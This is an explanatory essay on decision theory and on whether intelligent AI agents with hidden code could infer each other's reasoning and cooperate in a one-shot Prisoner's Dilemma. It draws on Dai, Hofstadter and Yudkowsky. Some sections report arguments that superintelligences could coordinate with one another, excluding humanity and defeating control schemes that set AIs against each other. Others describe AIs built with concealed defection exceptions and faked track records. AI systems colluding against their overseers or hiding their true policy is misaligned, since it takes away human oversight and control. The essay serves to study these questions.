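# Would highly intelligent AI agents know each other's decision procedures without proof?

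## The question and the ideas it rests on

The question is whether two highly intelligent artificial agents, meeting as strangers, could work out each other's decision procedures by reasoning alone. A decision procedure is the rule by which an agent turns what it knows and wants into a choice. If the agents cannot work this out, they may be unable to cooperate when each has something to gain by betraying the other. The question belongs to both decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and game theory, the study of choices whose results also depend on what other agents choose.

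Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gave the problem a concrete form in 2009 on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion under the essay *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Omega, an all-powerful experimenter who appears in many such puzzles, asks two skilled people to design one AI each. Each AI first faces some single-player puzzles. Then the two AIs play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, and neither can read the other's source code. Omega rewards each designer according to their AI's total score. The question is whether the AIs cooperate.

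Dai did not think it irrational for people to defect in a game they play only once. Dai thought designers who would defect should want their AIs to defect too, even if that means adding an exception to an otherwise uniform way of choosing. But Dai also thought a good way of choosing should not need exceptions, and admitted to being confused about the right solution.

### The game

In the table, the first number in each cell is the agent's own payoff and the second is the other agent's.

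| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting brings 3 and cooperating brings 2. If the other agent defects, defecting brings 0 and cooperating brings −1. The agent gains 1 by defecting in either case, so it seems to have no need to find out what the other will do. If the agent is uncertain and thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, defecting is still better by 1 whatever *p* is, as long as the agent's own choice leaves *p* unchanged. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1, and defecting is worth 3*p*.

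Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The other agent faces the same table, so the same argument leads it to defect, and both get 0 when each could have had 2. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) states that whenever the payoffs have this order, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. *Math for AI safety* (2026) adds to the argument the condition that the players are opaque to each other.

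The payoffs have to include everything each player cares about, including any sympathy for the other player. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky (2008) complained that the usual story of two arrested criminals obscures this, because readers cannot help feeling for the accomplice. His version sets humanity, which places no value on paperclips, against an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in its universe. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that the other agent can turn into paperclips. Mutual cooperation saves two billion people and yields two paperclips, while mutual defection saves one billion and yields one. If humanity alone defects, it saves three billion people and the other agent gets no paperclips.

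Kindness therefore cannot help the two AIs in this dilemma. If each cared equally about both payoffs in the table above, it would value their sum: 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for a one-sided betrayal, and 0 for mutual defection. Each would then cooperate whatever the other did, so there would be no dilemma.

### Causal and logical decision theory

Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the standard example, Newcomb's Problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that she would take both. Her choice cannot change a prediction that has already been made, so a causal decision theorist takes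 both boxes and gets $1,000 more than she would have gotten from the opaque box alone. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take both boxes average $11,000, while agents who take only the opaque box average $990,000.

Causal decision theorists answer that Newcomb's Problem rewards irrationality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can also grant that someone who expects to face the problem should cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is still irrational when the time comes to choose. This is relevant to Dai's two designers, because building an AI amounts to choosing its disposition. But the disposition helps in Newcomb's Problem because the predictor detects it, and an AI that cannot read the other AI's code may not detect its disposition.

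Logical decision theory is a family of rules whose main members are timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. An agent following one of them chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone computes or predicts that output. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the idea with a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, who sit in separate rooms and know that they reason in the same way. A causal agent notes that her act does not affect her twin's and that defecting gains a little whatever her twin does. Both twins therefore defect and, under the payoffs above, get 0 each. A functional agent instead asks how the reasoning she shares with her twin should conclude. They get 2 each if it concludes in cooperation and 0 each if it concludes in defection, so she cooperates.

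The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each player, with the other player's choice taking the place of the prediction. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) records an objection from Bermúdez: a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma by definition doesn't know the other's choice, so her own act cannot be evidence about it. On that view, agents who can infer each other's decisions are playing a different game with the same payoffs. The disagreement seems to be more about what to call the game than about how to act in it.

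*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* notes that many in the rationality community (the circle around LessWrong) take the theory very seriously and that academic decision theorists do not. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also points out a technical gap. To weigh an option, a functional agent has to suppose that a mathematical function returns something other than what it in fact returns. Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to compute the probability of outcomes under that impossible supposition, which they flag as the main open question. Dai's essay has a similar gap and fills it with a placeholder, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow supplies beliefs about what a choice would imply. The gap does little harm in the twins example, which stipulates that the twins reason alike, but it is most of the difficulty for two AIs from different designers.

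### Logical correlation and common knowledge

Twins are the extreme case of logical correlation, a dependence between two agents' choices that comes from similar reasoning rather than physical influence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure what the other displays, even if their designs differ.

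They distinguish this from merely statistical correlation. In their example, an imaginary lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Smokers then get cancer more often, but abstaining does not protect anyone, because the lesion does not compute or predict anyone's decision. A functional agent who enjoys smoking therefore smokes.

Logical correlation comes in degrees. *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes programs whose code differs but whose outputs always match, and others whose outputs match only on some inputs. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) name two ways the similarity might arise. Agents can share an origin, as when developers build several AIs on one base model, or they can independently arrive at analogous solutions to a similar task. Two AIs from unconnected designers, or from different planets, could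 become similar only in the second way.

An agent that has detected a correlation must also consider what the other agent has detected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains this with a class of students who each arrive knowing that the instructor will be late. Each might think that she alone knows. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

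The difference can determine the outcome of a Prisoner's Dilemma. A conditional cooperator is an agent that cooperates only if it expects the other's cooperation to depend on its own. Suppose two conditional cooperators have each correctly identified the other, but one doubts whether the other has identified *it*. The doubting agent expects the other to defect, so it defects.

The content of the common knowledge also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who would both gain by helping with each other's harvest. Once the farmer whose crop ripens first has received help, he has nothing to gain by returning it, so he would not. His neighbour knows that he is rational, foresees this and does not help him. Both farmers predict each other correctly, but a good part of both crops rots.

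### What one agent might know about another

"Knowing how the other agent decides" can mean knowing its next action, its decision procedure, its values or its exact code.

An agent that knows only what the other will do next, and treats this as settled, has no reason to cooperate. It does better by defecting if the other will cooperate (getting 3 instead of 2), and also if the other will defect.

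A conditional cooperator needs to know about the other agent's decision procedure, because that procedure determines how the other agent's choice would change with circumstances, including what it expects the conditional cooperator to do.

An agent's values are separate from its decision procedure. In Yudkowsky's example, humanity knows exactly what the paperclip agent wants but still cannot tell whether it will cooperate. Two agents that both want only money can choose differently in Newcomb's Problem, and agents can follow the same decision procedure even if their aims have nothing in common.

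The exact code determines an agent's decision procedure, but it is more than a conditional cooperator strictly needs, since many different programs can carry out the same procedure. Having the code also doesn't guarantee understanding it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Analysing the code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

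Believing one of these facts, knowing it and proving it are different. An agent can hold a belief with some degree of confidence and be wrong. To know a fact, the agent must at least have a true belief that rests on good grounds. Those grounds need not amount to proof, since people know a good deal about how their friends will behave without proving it. To prove a fact, the agent must derive it step by step in a formal system.

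Duclaux and colleagues treat transparency, meaning how much an agent's program learns about the other's program, as a scale from nothing, through a probability distribution over possible opponents, to the exact code. A program that has the exact code, and cooperates only after proving that the opponent will cooperate with it, is never betrayed, provided that its formal system proves only truths. A program that has only a probability distribution acts on belief rather than proof. It can cooperate when enough of the probability falls on cooperative opponents, but it loses if the actual opponent is not one of them. Even a proof covers only the code that the agent received, and the agent cannot establish by mathematics alone that the other party is really running that code.

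### Why intelligence may not be enough

The payoffs determine how much dependence a conditional cooperator needs. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent cooperates, supposing the agent's own procedure outputs "cooperate", and *q* the same probability supposing it outputs "defect". Cooperating is worth 3*p* − 1 and defecting 3*q*, so cooperating is better when *p* − *q* is greater than 1/3. A causal decision theorist sets *p* equal to *q*, because the act has no effect on the other agent, and so always defects, while a logical decision theorist lets *p* and *q* differ.

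Whether an agent should cooperate depends on the gap between the other's chance of cooperating if the agent cooperates and if it defects. That chance can be high without any gap. An agent that is 90% sure the other will cooperate, whatever it does itself, should defect, for an expected payoff of 2.7 rather than 1.7. If the chance is only 70% when the agent cooperates and 30% when it defects, it should cooperate, for 1.1 rather than 0.9.

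Knowing that the other agent is highly intelligent does not by itself create this gap. Two highly intelligent causal decision theorists would predict each other without error, and both would defect. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark of language models in which the stronger reasoners defected more readily in one-shot play. This is limited evidence, since those models are far from the idealised agents in Dai's scenario, but it counts against assuming that better reasoning brings cooperation.

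Hidden code can also let a player deviate without being detected. Duclaux and colleagues define an undetectable deviation as, roughly, a change in what a program does that alters nothing the other program can observe about it. If an agent's owner can swap a cooperative program for an indistinguishable one that defects, the other agent's cooperation cannot depend on which of the two is running. When both players can do this, the only stable outcomes (leaving randomised choices aside) are those of the ordinary game, which here means mutual defection. The theorem holds one player's program fixed while the other player deviates. A logical decision theorist would dispute that step for players who reason similarly enough, because on that view, if one player decides to deviate, the other is probably making the same decision.

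The hope that rationality alone could supply the dependence is older than the discussion of AI. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate (recounted in Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). Hofstadter reached the same conclusion in a June 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), and called such players superrational. The game theorist Ken Binmore disagreed in the 1980s, arguing that a player has to be able to cope with opponents who reason differently, and that rational play includes exploiting them when they play badly.

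## The case that intelligence is enough

### Hofstadter's superrationality

The cognitive scientist Hofstadter begins the argument in his columns with arithmetic. If a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California each divide 507 by 13, both get 39, though neither influences the other. Hofstadter thought the same should hold for players who face the same dilemma and rely on reasoning alone. If reasoning leads to an answer, it leads all of them to the same answer, so either they all cooperate or they all defect. Each player does better if they all cooperate than if they all defect, so each cooperates.

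For this to work, each superrational player must reason well, count on the others to reason well, count on them to count on everyone else, and so on. Hofstadter also checked whether the players would do better by leaving the choice to chance. Under the payoffs used here, if both players cooperate with the same probability *r*, each player's expected payoff is 2*r*² + 3*r*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *r*) = 2*r*, which is highest when both are certain to cooperate.

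Hofstadter posed the dilemma by letter to twenty people he knew. Each made a single choice, which applied to their pairings with all nineteen others. Two cooperators earned $3 each from their pairing and two defectors earned $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 and the cooperator earned nothing. Each person would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen people defected and received $43 each, and six cooperated and received $15 each.

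Some of the six cooperated for reasons unrelated to superrationality. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it. Another player did not want to go on record in a magazine as a defector.

One defector, Scott Buresh, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time. He assumed he was typical, so he expected six or seven cooperators, and he worked out that defecting paid more against such a group. His forecast, made by using his own mind as a model of the others, was almost exactly right. But he took their choices as settled once he had predicted them, and an agent that does this will always defect.

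Hofstadter then invited the readers of his June 1983 column to enter a lottery. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and readers could claim as many entries as they liked. He guessed that about 10,000 people would think seriously about it. By his calculation, each of them should have rolled an imaginary die with 6,667 faces and sent in a single entry only if one particular face came up. The expected prize would then have been nearly $520,000. Over 2,000 people wrote in, and 1,133 of them asked for one entry. But nine asked for a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) and fourteen for a googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros), which reduced the prize to effectively zero.

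Neither result refutes Hofstadter's argument, which concerns players who know each other to be superrational. But both suggest that ordinary intelligence seldom makes people superrational, even in a problem designed to encourage it.

Hofstadter also described a game in which intelligence might do harm. His friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, imagined twenty former classmates in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who held back get nothing. Holding back earns more on average only if the chance that all nineteen others hold back is above 10%. If they decide independently, each must be about 89% likely to hold back. A player who suspects that one other player might waver has some reason to waver too, then realises that everyone else can see this, and soon pushes the button. Hofstadter thought brighter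 players would decide to push sooner.

### The objection that two choices remain two

The standard objection to superrationality is that two agents who reason the same way still make separate choices. The logician Raymond Smullyan told Hofstadter that defecting is correct even against one's own twin or clone.

Someone who takes this view can accept everything Hofstadter says about arithmetic. If the argument for defecting is valid, all rational players will see that and defect. The universality of reason implies that their answers will match, but not which answer they will give. The schoolgirl knows that the boy's answer will be the same as hers, but she cannot make both answers 49 by preferring 49. Hofstadter says that "choice" is a misleading word for what his players do. Yet in the last step of his argument, he compares a world where everyone cooperates with one where everyone defects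 and picks the better one, as if the answer were still open.

That step also needs the premise that an agent should evaluate each option by supposing that everyone who reasons as it does takes the same option. Logical decision theorists accept this premise and causal decision theorists reject it. The philosopher Spohn defined "dependency equilibria," which include mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He acknowledged that these equilibria seem to require each player's act to cause the other's, which would be an unintelligible loop, and he devoted most of his effort to making causal sense of them.

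Cooperators do better, but that does not settle the matter either. Causal decision theorists can answer, as they do about Newcomb's Problem, that the situation rewards irrationality. Schwarz says this in *On Functional Decision Theory* even about a version of the problem with transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares instead judge a decision procedure by how well it works out for the agent.

Hofstadter suggested that human logic might be unable to decide whether one-shot cooperation is rational, so some civilisations could adopt as an axiom that it is, and others that it is not. He expected the first kind to survive longer. But if either axiom can be adopted consistently, a perfectly logical agent still needs some evidence about which one a stranger has adopted.

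A later refinement drops the assumption that everyone reasons alike. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Hofstadter's Superrationality* would have cooperated with copies of himself and defected against traditional game theorists. He would also have defected against people who cooperate on moral grounds, because they would cooperate whatever he decided. On this view, a player in effect chooses for everyone who reasons the same way, and has to estimate how many such players there are.

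### Yudkowsky's replies to Dai

In his 2009 replies to Dai, Yudkowsky developed a similar idea for AIs. Dai had argued that the two human designers' minds are not logically related, so each designer wants an AI that defects. Yudkowsky answered that this argument undermines itself, because Dai applied the same reasoning to both designers and concluded that both would defect. If that reasoning leads both to the same choice, their choices are logically dependent, even though neither physically affects the other.

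Dai replied that he was assuming a world in which agents cannot know or guess each other's code. He asked what evidence two AIs from different planets could have about each other, and what would happen if either could fake it. Yudkowsky responded that Dai was already guessing the strangers' code whenever he predicted that they would defect. An agent's choice is the output of its code, so predicting the choice means guessing that output. The guess may be vague, but Dai was confident enough in it to base his advice to designers on it.

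Yudkowsky thought such guesses presuppose logical correlation. He argued that if people saw three encounters between unrelated alien civilisations end in mutual cooperation, they would expect a fourth to end the same way. After three mutual defections they would expect another, and Yudkowsky said he would then conclude that he had been wrong. No physical influence connects the civilisations, so he attributed these expectations to a belief that different species end up reasoning in similar ways. He compared the species to computers in distant galaxies that all factorise 123,456.

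Reading the other agent's code would be another, much stronger source of correlation. But Yudkowsky thought Dai was wrong to treat it as the only source, as though modelling another agent always required examining its code in detail. In a related exchange, he pointed out that people readily assume a superintelligence from a faraway galaxy would pursue some goal rather than always choose the alphabetically first option, which is a conclusion about code they haven't seen.

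Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the 2009 discussion, went further and argued that merely knowing another agent exists already creates some logical dependence between the two. He called the amount minuscule and left open how anyone could use it, but he thought it differed only in degree from the dependence between agents who know each other very well. If Nesov is right, Dai's hidden code does not rule out dependence altogether. But under the payoffs used here, the agents still need enough of it that the other's chance of cooperating changes by more than a third.

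Yudkowsky's argument is strong against the claim that strangers' choices are independent, but it does less to show that they depend on each other in a way that justifies cooperation. The aliens who defected three times might all be causal decision theorists, who are easy to predict but would defect whatever a conditional cooperator did. Or their choices might be alike only because of similar origins, a statistical correlation like the one in the smoking example. To cooperate, an agent needs evidence that the other would reach the same conclusion it did, whether that was to cooperate or to defect.

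Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He told Dai that if most agents reach their choices for many different reasons, the few agents that follow timeless decision theory should defect. But he objected to Dai holding the other player's choice constant while comparing options. He thought this assumed the answer, as causal decision theorists do when they hold the contents of the boxes constant in Newcomb's Problem.

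### How an agent would use the correlation

Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) builds the theory on causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each factor to whatever it influences. His example is again a pair of distant calculators, both about to multiply 123 by 456. Suppose an observer knows the exact starting state of both but has not done the multiplication. On the standard reading of the graph, the observer's remaining uncertainties about the two displays should be independent, yet seeing one display reveals the other.

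Yudkowsky inferred that the graph needs an extra node for the unknown result of the multiplication, with an arrow from it to each display. The extra node also works for unreliable calculators. If two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, the observer will trust the matching pair. An imperfect copy of a calculation still gives evidence about its result.

A timeless agent's model of the world includes a node for its own decision. To evaluate an option, the agent sets the node to that option and works out what would follow. It weights the value of each possible outcome by the outcome's probability under that supposition, adds up the weighted values, and chooses the option with the highest total.

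It is clear how the outputs of two calculators with the same task are connected. Two strangers would have to estimate how closely their decisions are connected, and here the theory is incomplete. Yudkowsky listed computations "uncertainly correlated to other computations" among the cases it did not yet handle properly. When Dai complained that nobody knew how to calculate the correlation between two agents that are not identical, Yudkowsky agreed that he had no good formal theory, but replied that people reason intuitively about such things all the time, with apparently good results. That may be a fair reply about agents in general, but it gives little idea of how accurate an estimate about an alien AI would be.

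### The rule for a one-shot game

Yudkowsky's rule for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate if and only if choosing to cooperate makes the other agent sufficiently more likely to cooperate, given the payoffs. The agent has to consider all the opponents it might be facing and what each of them might know. The table applies the rule to five opponents, using the payoffs from the previous section.

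| Opponent | Chance it cooperates if the agent cooperates | Chance it cooperates if the agent defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Rule's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact twin | 100% | 0% | 2 | 0 | Cooperate |
| Always defects | 0% | 0% | −1 | 0 | Defect |
| Always cooperates | 100% | 100% | 2 | 3 | Defect |
| 50% likely to reason as the agent does, otherwise defects | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 | Cooperate |
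| 20% likely to reason as the agent does, otherwise defects | 20% | 0% | −0.4 | 0 | Defect |

Under Yudkowsky's rule, even a clever agent defects against strangers whose reasoning has too little to do with its own, and against those who would cooperate whatever it does. He warned against building an AI that cooperates with strangers out of something like human honour, because a timeless agent would exploit it. A player following his rule would have defected against Dennett.

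Yudkowsky also used the rule to answer Dai's worry about exceptions. He said he had no need to write a special case for defecting against an alien paperclip maximiser, because an AI that followed the general rule would work out when it ought to defect and do so anyway. If designers had good reason to add secret exceptions, other AIs would expect this and become less willing to cooperate. Dai's reply concerned the hidden defector, an agent that defects but that others cannot tell apart from a conditional cooperator.

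Yudkowsky also agreed with Dai that if timeless AIs cannot recognise one another, they should cooperate only where the likely gains are large enough compared with the damage a defector could do. He thought many kinds of agents would converge on timeless decision theory, but he left it to the AIs to estimate how many had.

The best choice therefore depends on the size of the correlated group. Suppose a fraction *f* of the agents that an agent might meet reason exactly as it does, while the rest choose independently of it. If the agent cooperates, the chance that a random stranger cooperates is higher by *f* than if it defects, however cooperative the rest are. Under these payoffs, the group should cooperate if it makes up more than a third of the population, and defect if it is smaller.

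In the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky considered whether a small group could take advantage of this by defecting while larger groups cooperate. He argued that if every small group reasons this way, they together form one large group whose defections are correlated. He also argued that an agent can't leave a large group by adding randomness to its decision, because others in the group would have the same idea.

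But he also sometimes suspected that most AIs in the universe are paperclip maximisers that someone built by accident. If nobody could verify code or tell these AIs from those that careful designers had built successfully, he thought the designers might be able to exploit how few of them there were. He called his understanding of these issues shaky and said he would not try this in real life. So even the main defender of the view that intelligence is enough did not think that intelligence guarantees cooperation between strangers with hidden code.

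Another participant in the 2009 discussion pointed out that even if both agents know they follow timeless decision theory, they may disagree about how to share the gains from cooperation. Suppose one agent always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time. The first expects 0.5 and the second 2.5, so both do better than the 0 from mutual defection. No other arrangement would improve one agent's result without worsening the other's, so the second agent might hold out for this one. The game's symmetry makes equal shares a natural choice, but agents that differ in power or patience may not regard their situations as symmetrical.

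### Later statements

Yudkowsky has since applied the argument to AI safety, with more confidence. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022; revised version last updated May 2025), he criticises plans to control powerful AIs by setting them against each other. He argues that such plans stop working once the AIs can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, or about probability distributions over it. Dai's scenario is covered by the second possibility, since each agent has only a range of guesses about what the other is running. Yudkowsky predicts that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate and leave out humanity, because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

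The essay's main example supports this claim less than it may seem. One AI secretly wants staples and designs nanotechnology, and another secretly wants paperclips and checks the designs. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. The two can cooperate even if the designer never learns what the checker wants. But the example assumes that the checker can verify the designer's commitment, and Dai's two AIs have no way to verify anything about each other.

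In a later forum exchange about collusion between AIs, Yudkowsky described a method that does not require verification. Each superintelligence would simulate a range of minds that the others might have, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation from them, given that it cooperated itself. Their goals could differ, as long as they were not exact opposites or something equally exotic. When a critic asked for something closer to a theorem, Yudkowsky replied that he did not expect a formal proof. He granted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences must include one that would defect against the others. His claim was about the superintelligences that people are likely to build, so it depends on their other traits as well as their intelligence.

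## The case that inference is not enough without proof

### The designer's exception

Yudkowsky's prediction concerns the AIs that people are likely to build. Dai objected that the real players are the two human designers, Alice and Bob, because Omega rewards each of them according to their AI's score. Bob's AI will never see the code of Alice's AI, so nothing Alice writes in it can change what Bob's AI does. She can therefore take an AI that follows timeless decision theory, add an exception that makes it defect in this one game, and gain 1 whatever Bob's AI does, and Bob can do the same.

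Dai did not want the AIs to defect, but thought the rules of the game made it inevitable. Dai later accepted that the designers might cooperate, but still thought it unlikely. Dai thought the AIs might cooperate if someone invented a way for them to prove their source code. But if each AI knows only that good reasoning should have led both to the same decision theory, Dai argued, "that isn't enough."

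This also challenged timeless decision theory itself. Without an exception, a timeless AI would defect against another timeless AI only if it believed that the other wasn't timeless, or that their decisions were independent even though both were timeless. Alice would have to program her AI with a falsehood to make it believe the other wasn't timeless, and Dai did not see how the decisions could be independent. Dai suspected that if Alice really should want her AI to defect, timeless decision theory was not the final answer.

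Dai sketched an alternative called exceptionless decision theory. In each situation, an AI following it works out which response its creator would have chosen for that situation, given unlimited time, and gives that response. If the creator, Alice, is a causal decision theorist, she would want a predictor that examines her finished AI to expect it to take one box. But she gains nothing from an AI that cooperates when nobody can examine it. Dai therefore conjectured that her AI would take one box in Newcomb's Problem and defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

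Such an AI does at least as well as a timeless AI would in the same world, provided other AIs cannot tell the two apart. Dai acknowledged that a world full of exceptionless AIs would do worse than a world full of timeless ones. Yudkowsky objected that all the theory's complexity was hidden in the words "would want."

In a later forum exchange, one participant argued that rational agents always cooperate with each other. A critic proposed copying that participant's agent and adding one line that would make the copy defect against the original. The copy would otherwise behave identically, and it would get 3 while the original got −1. The first participant answered that the original would see the added line and defect too, so the copy would gain nothing and was not rational. The critic said he would not have objected to a claim limited to agents that can read and trust each other's code. When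 the code is hidden, the original cannot detect the added line, so it cannot respond to it.

### Lesions, erased memories and aliens

Another participant in the 2009 discussion thought the designers' decisions must be related, because both want to do whatever wins and their situations are symmetrical, so there is only one winning choice. Dai replied with the example of a designer whose brain lesion makes him defect unconsciously but leaves his skill at building AIs intact. If everyone else builds AIs that cooperate, his AI exploits them all and takes over the world.

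The participant answered that this designer just got lucky. Other people can't win by giving themselves lesions, because that would be a deliberate decision to defect, and people who reason similarly would make it too. Everyone else should still cooperate even though one such designer exists. If one AI in a hundred defects, the others still average 1.97 by cooperating, compared with 0 if they all defect. Yudkowsky added that the lesion has to be rare and unpredictable. If other AIs can predict that a designer's AI will defect, they will defect against it, and it will get 0.

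Dai then gave an example with a deliberate plan in place of the lesion. Suppose Dai had pretended to agree with Yudkowsky, never argued with him in public, and built an AI that is timeless except that it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Once running, the AI alters Dai's brain so that Dai sincerely remembers building an ordinary timeless AI. The only remaining evidence of the exception is in the AI's own code, and the AI wins against every AI that Yudkowsky's followers have built. Dai asked why anyone in this position should change their mind.

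Dai thought this case was likely to arise, because some designer is bound to share Dai's intuition and resist persuasion. But if so, other AIs can predict that such designers will exist. Because of the erased memory, they can't tell which AIs contain the exception, but they can still estimate how common it is.

In Dai's alien example, a human-built AI meets a paperclip maximiser from a long-lost alien race. Neither AI has enough information or computing power to predict what the other's designers chose. Dai expected people to want the human-built AI to defect. He argued that even if both AIs believed that all advanced minds converge on one decision theory, it could not be timeless decision theory, because that theory would make the human-built AI cooperate, so its designers would have overridden it.

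One participant said that he would not program the AI to defect. He expected other careful AI designers to make the same decision, and the alien paperclip maximiser to predict it by simulation or more general reasoning. He was therefore assuming that the maximiser had the predictive ability that Dai had ruled out.

Dai later argued that if the human AI knows nothing about the alien's creator, it has to estimate what fraction of AI builders in the universe follow timeless decision theory. Dai saw no reason for evolution to produce such builders, or minds that would adopt the theory once they discovered it. The fraction therefore seemed low, so Dai expected the human AI to defect. Yudkowsky agreed that evolution would not produce the theory directly, but he thought many agents would reach it by changing themselves.

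The AI could also look for evidence about the particular stranger it has met. Dai asked what would happen if the stranger could fake this evidence almost perfectly. Suppose 30% of the AIs it might meet are conditional cooperators, and all of them have a long record of keeping agreements. If half of the hidden defectors can fake such a record, a stranger with the record has a 46% chance of being a conditional cooperator, which is enough to justify cooperating under the payoffs used here. If 90% of them can fake it, the chance falls to 32%, which is not enough. The single-player puzzles in Omega's contest would also be poor evidence, because a timeless AI and an AI with Alice's exception would both take one box.

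In another discussion, Dai described a kind of evidence that would be harder to fake. A sufficiently powerful AI might deduce the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, and simulate history up to the other AI's creation. One participant objected that the AI still wouldn't know which part of the simulated universe it was in, so it would be left with a set of candidates that fit its observations. Another pointed out that quantum events appear to be truly random, so even a perfect simulation might not reproduce the actual history.

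### Hidden defectors in a mixed population

If an AI cannot tell conditional cooperators from hidden defectors, its choice depends on how many conditional cooperators there are. Suppose they make up a share *p* of a large population and the rest are hidden defectors. Each AI plays once against a random stranger, and the conditional cooperators cooperate with everyone. A conditional cooperator then earns 2 with probability *p* and −1 otherwise, for an average of 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1. A hidden defector earns 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3*p*.

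| Share of conditional cooperators | Each conditional cooperator earns | Each hidden defector earns | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 33.3% | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

The hidden defectors always earn 1 more than the conditional cooperators. Yet everyone earns 2 in a world of conditional cooperators and 0 in a world of defectors. When a designer adds the exception, she gains 1 and the stranger her AI meets loses 3.

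If the conditional cooperators all defected instead, they would earn 0, so cooperating is better for them only when *p* is above one third. If *p* were 20%, they would stop cooperating, and the hidden defectors would then earn 0 too.

The threshold rises with the betrayed player's loss. If that loss were 4 instead of 1, conditional cooperators would earn 6*p* − 4, and they would need to make up more than two thirds of the population. If it were 98, the threshold would be 98%. Dai thought the threshold could be close to 100% if defectors can use their gains to reproduce or gather more resources, because a single defector could then start a chain reaction that leaves defectors holding everything.

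Dai accepted that the share and the payoffs would also have to be common knowledge. If a conditional cooperator thinks the others believe the share is only 20%, it should expect them to defect, so it should defect too.

Yudkowsky's main reply to the designer's exception was that other AIs would anticipate it and defect. Under these payoffs, however, they would defect only if at least two thirds of AIs had the exception. Below that share, conditional cooperators do better to keep cooperating, even though they know some strangers will betray them. The reply is much stronger when betrayal badly harms the one betrayed, or when an AI can tell that a particular stranger probably has the exception.

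Yudkowsky also considered a stricter policy, in which timeless AIs would all start defecting as soon as any group of noticeable size did. He was highly unsure whether this would work. The AIs enforcing it would lose a lot, because if 10% of AIs defected, the other 90% would each give up 1.7 to punish them.

Such a policy also deters only designers who can foresee it. Another participant imagined a large population of timeless agents in which a random mutation makes one child a causal decision theorist. He looks like everyone else and does better than his neighbours in every anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma. The participant asked what would stop such mutants from multiplying, since threats cannot deter evolution. If agents with higher payoffs have more children, the mutants' share would grow until cooperation was no longer worthwhile.

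### Dai's types of species

Dai tried to turn the disagreement into a formal problem by imagining a universe where nobody can physically prove what code an AI is running. Three types of intelligent species can arise there. In a Type A species, Yudkowsky's view is obvious to everyone, so they build timeless AIs. In a Type B species, Dai's view is obvious to everyone, so they build AIs that always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Intuitions vary among members of a Type C species. Some of them, whom Dai called Type D individuals, have no strong intuition or would rather settle the question formally. Dai counted humans as a Type C species and LessWrong participants as Type D individuals.

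Type A and Type B species will build the same AIs whatever a Type D individual decides. Her decision is correlated mainly with those of other Type D individuals. Timeless AIs may predict what Type D individuals will build, but if there are few Type D individuals, this hardly changes what a timeless AI should expect from a stranger. Dai concluded that if Type D individuals are rare, they should build defectors.

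Suppose Type A species build 50% of all AIs, Type D individuals build 10%, and the rest are defectors. Type D individuals then do better by building defectors, which earn 1.5 each, than timeless AIs, which earn 0.8 each. If Type A species instead build 35% and Type D individuals build 40%, Type D individuals do better with timeless AIs, which earn 1.25 each, compared with 1.05 for defectors.

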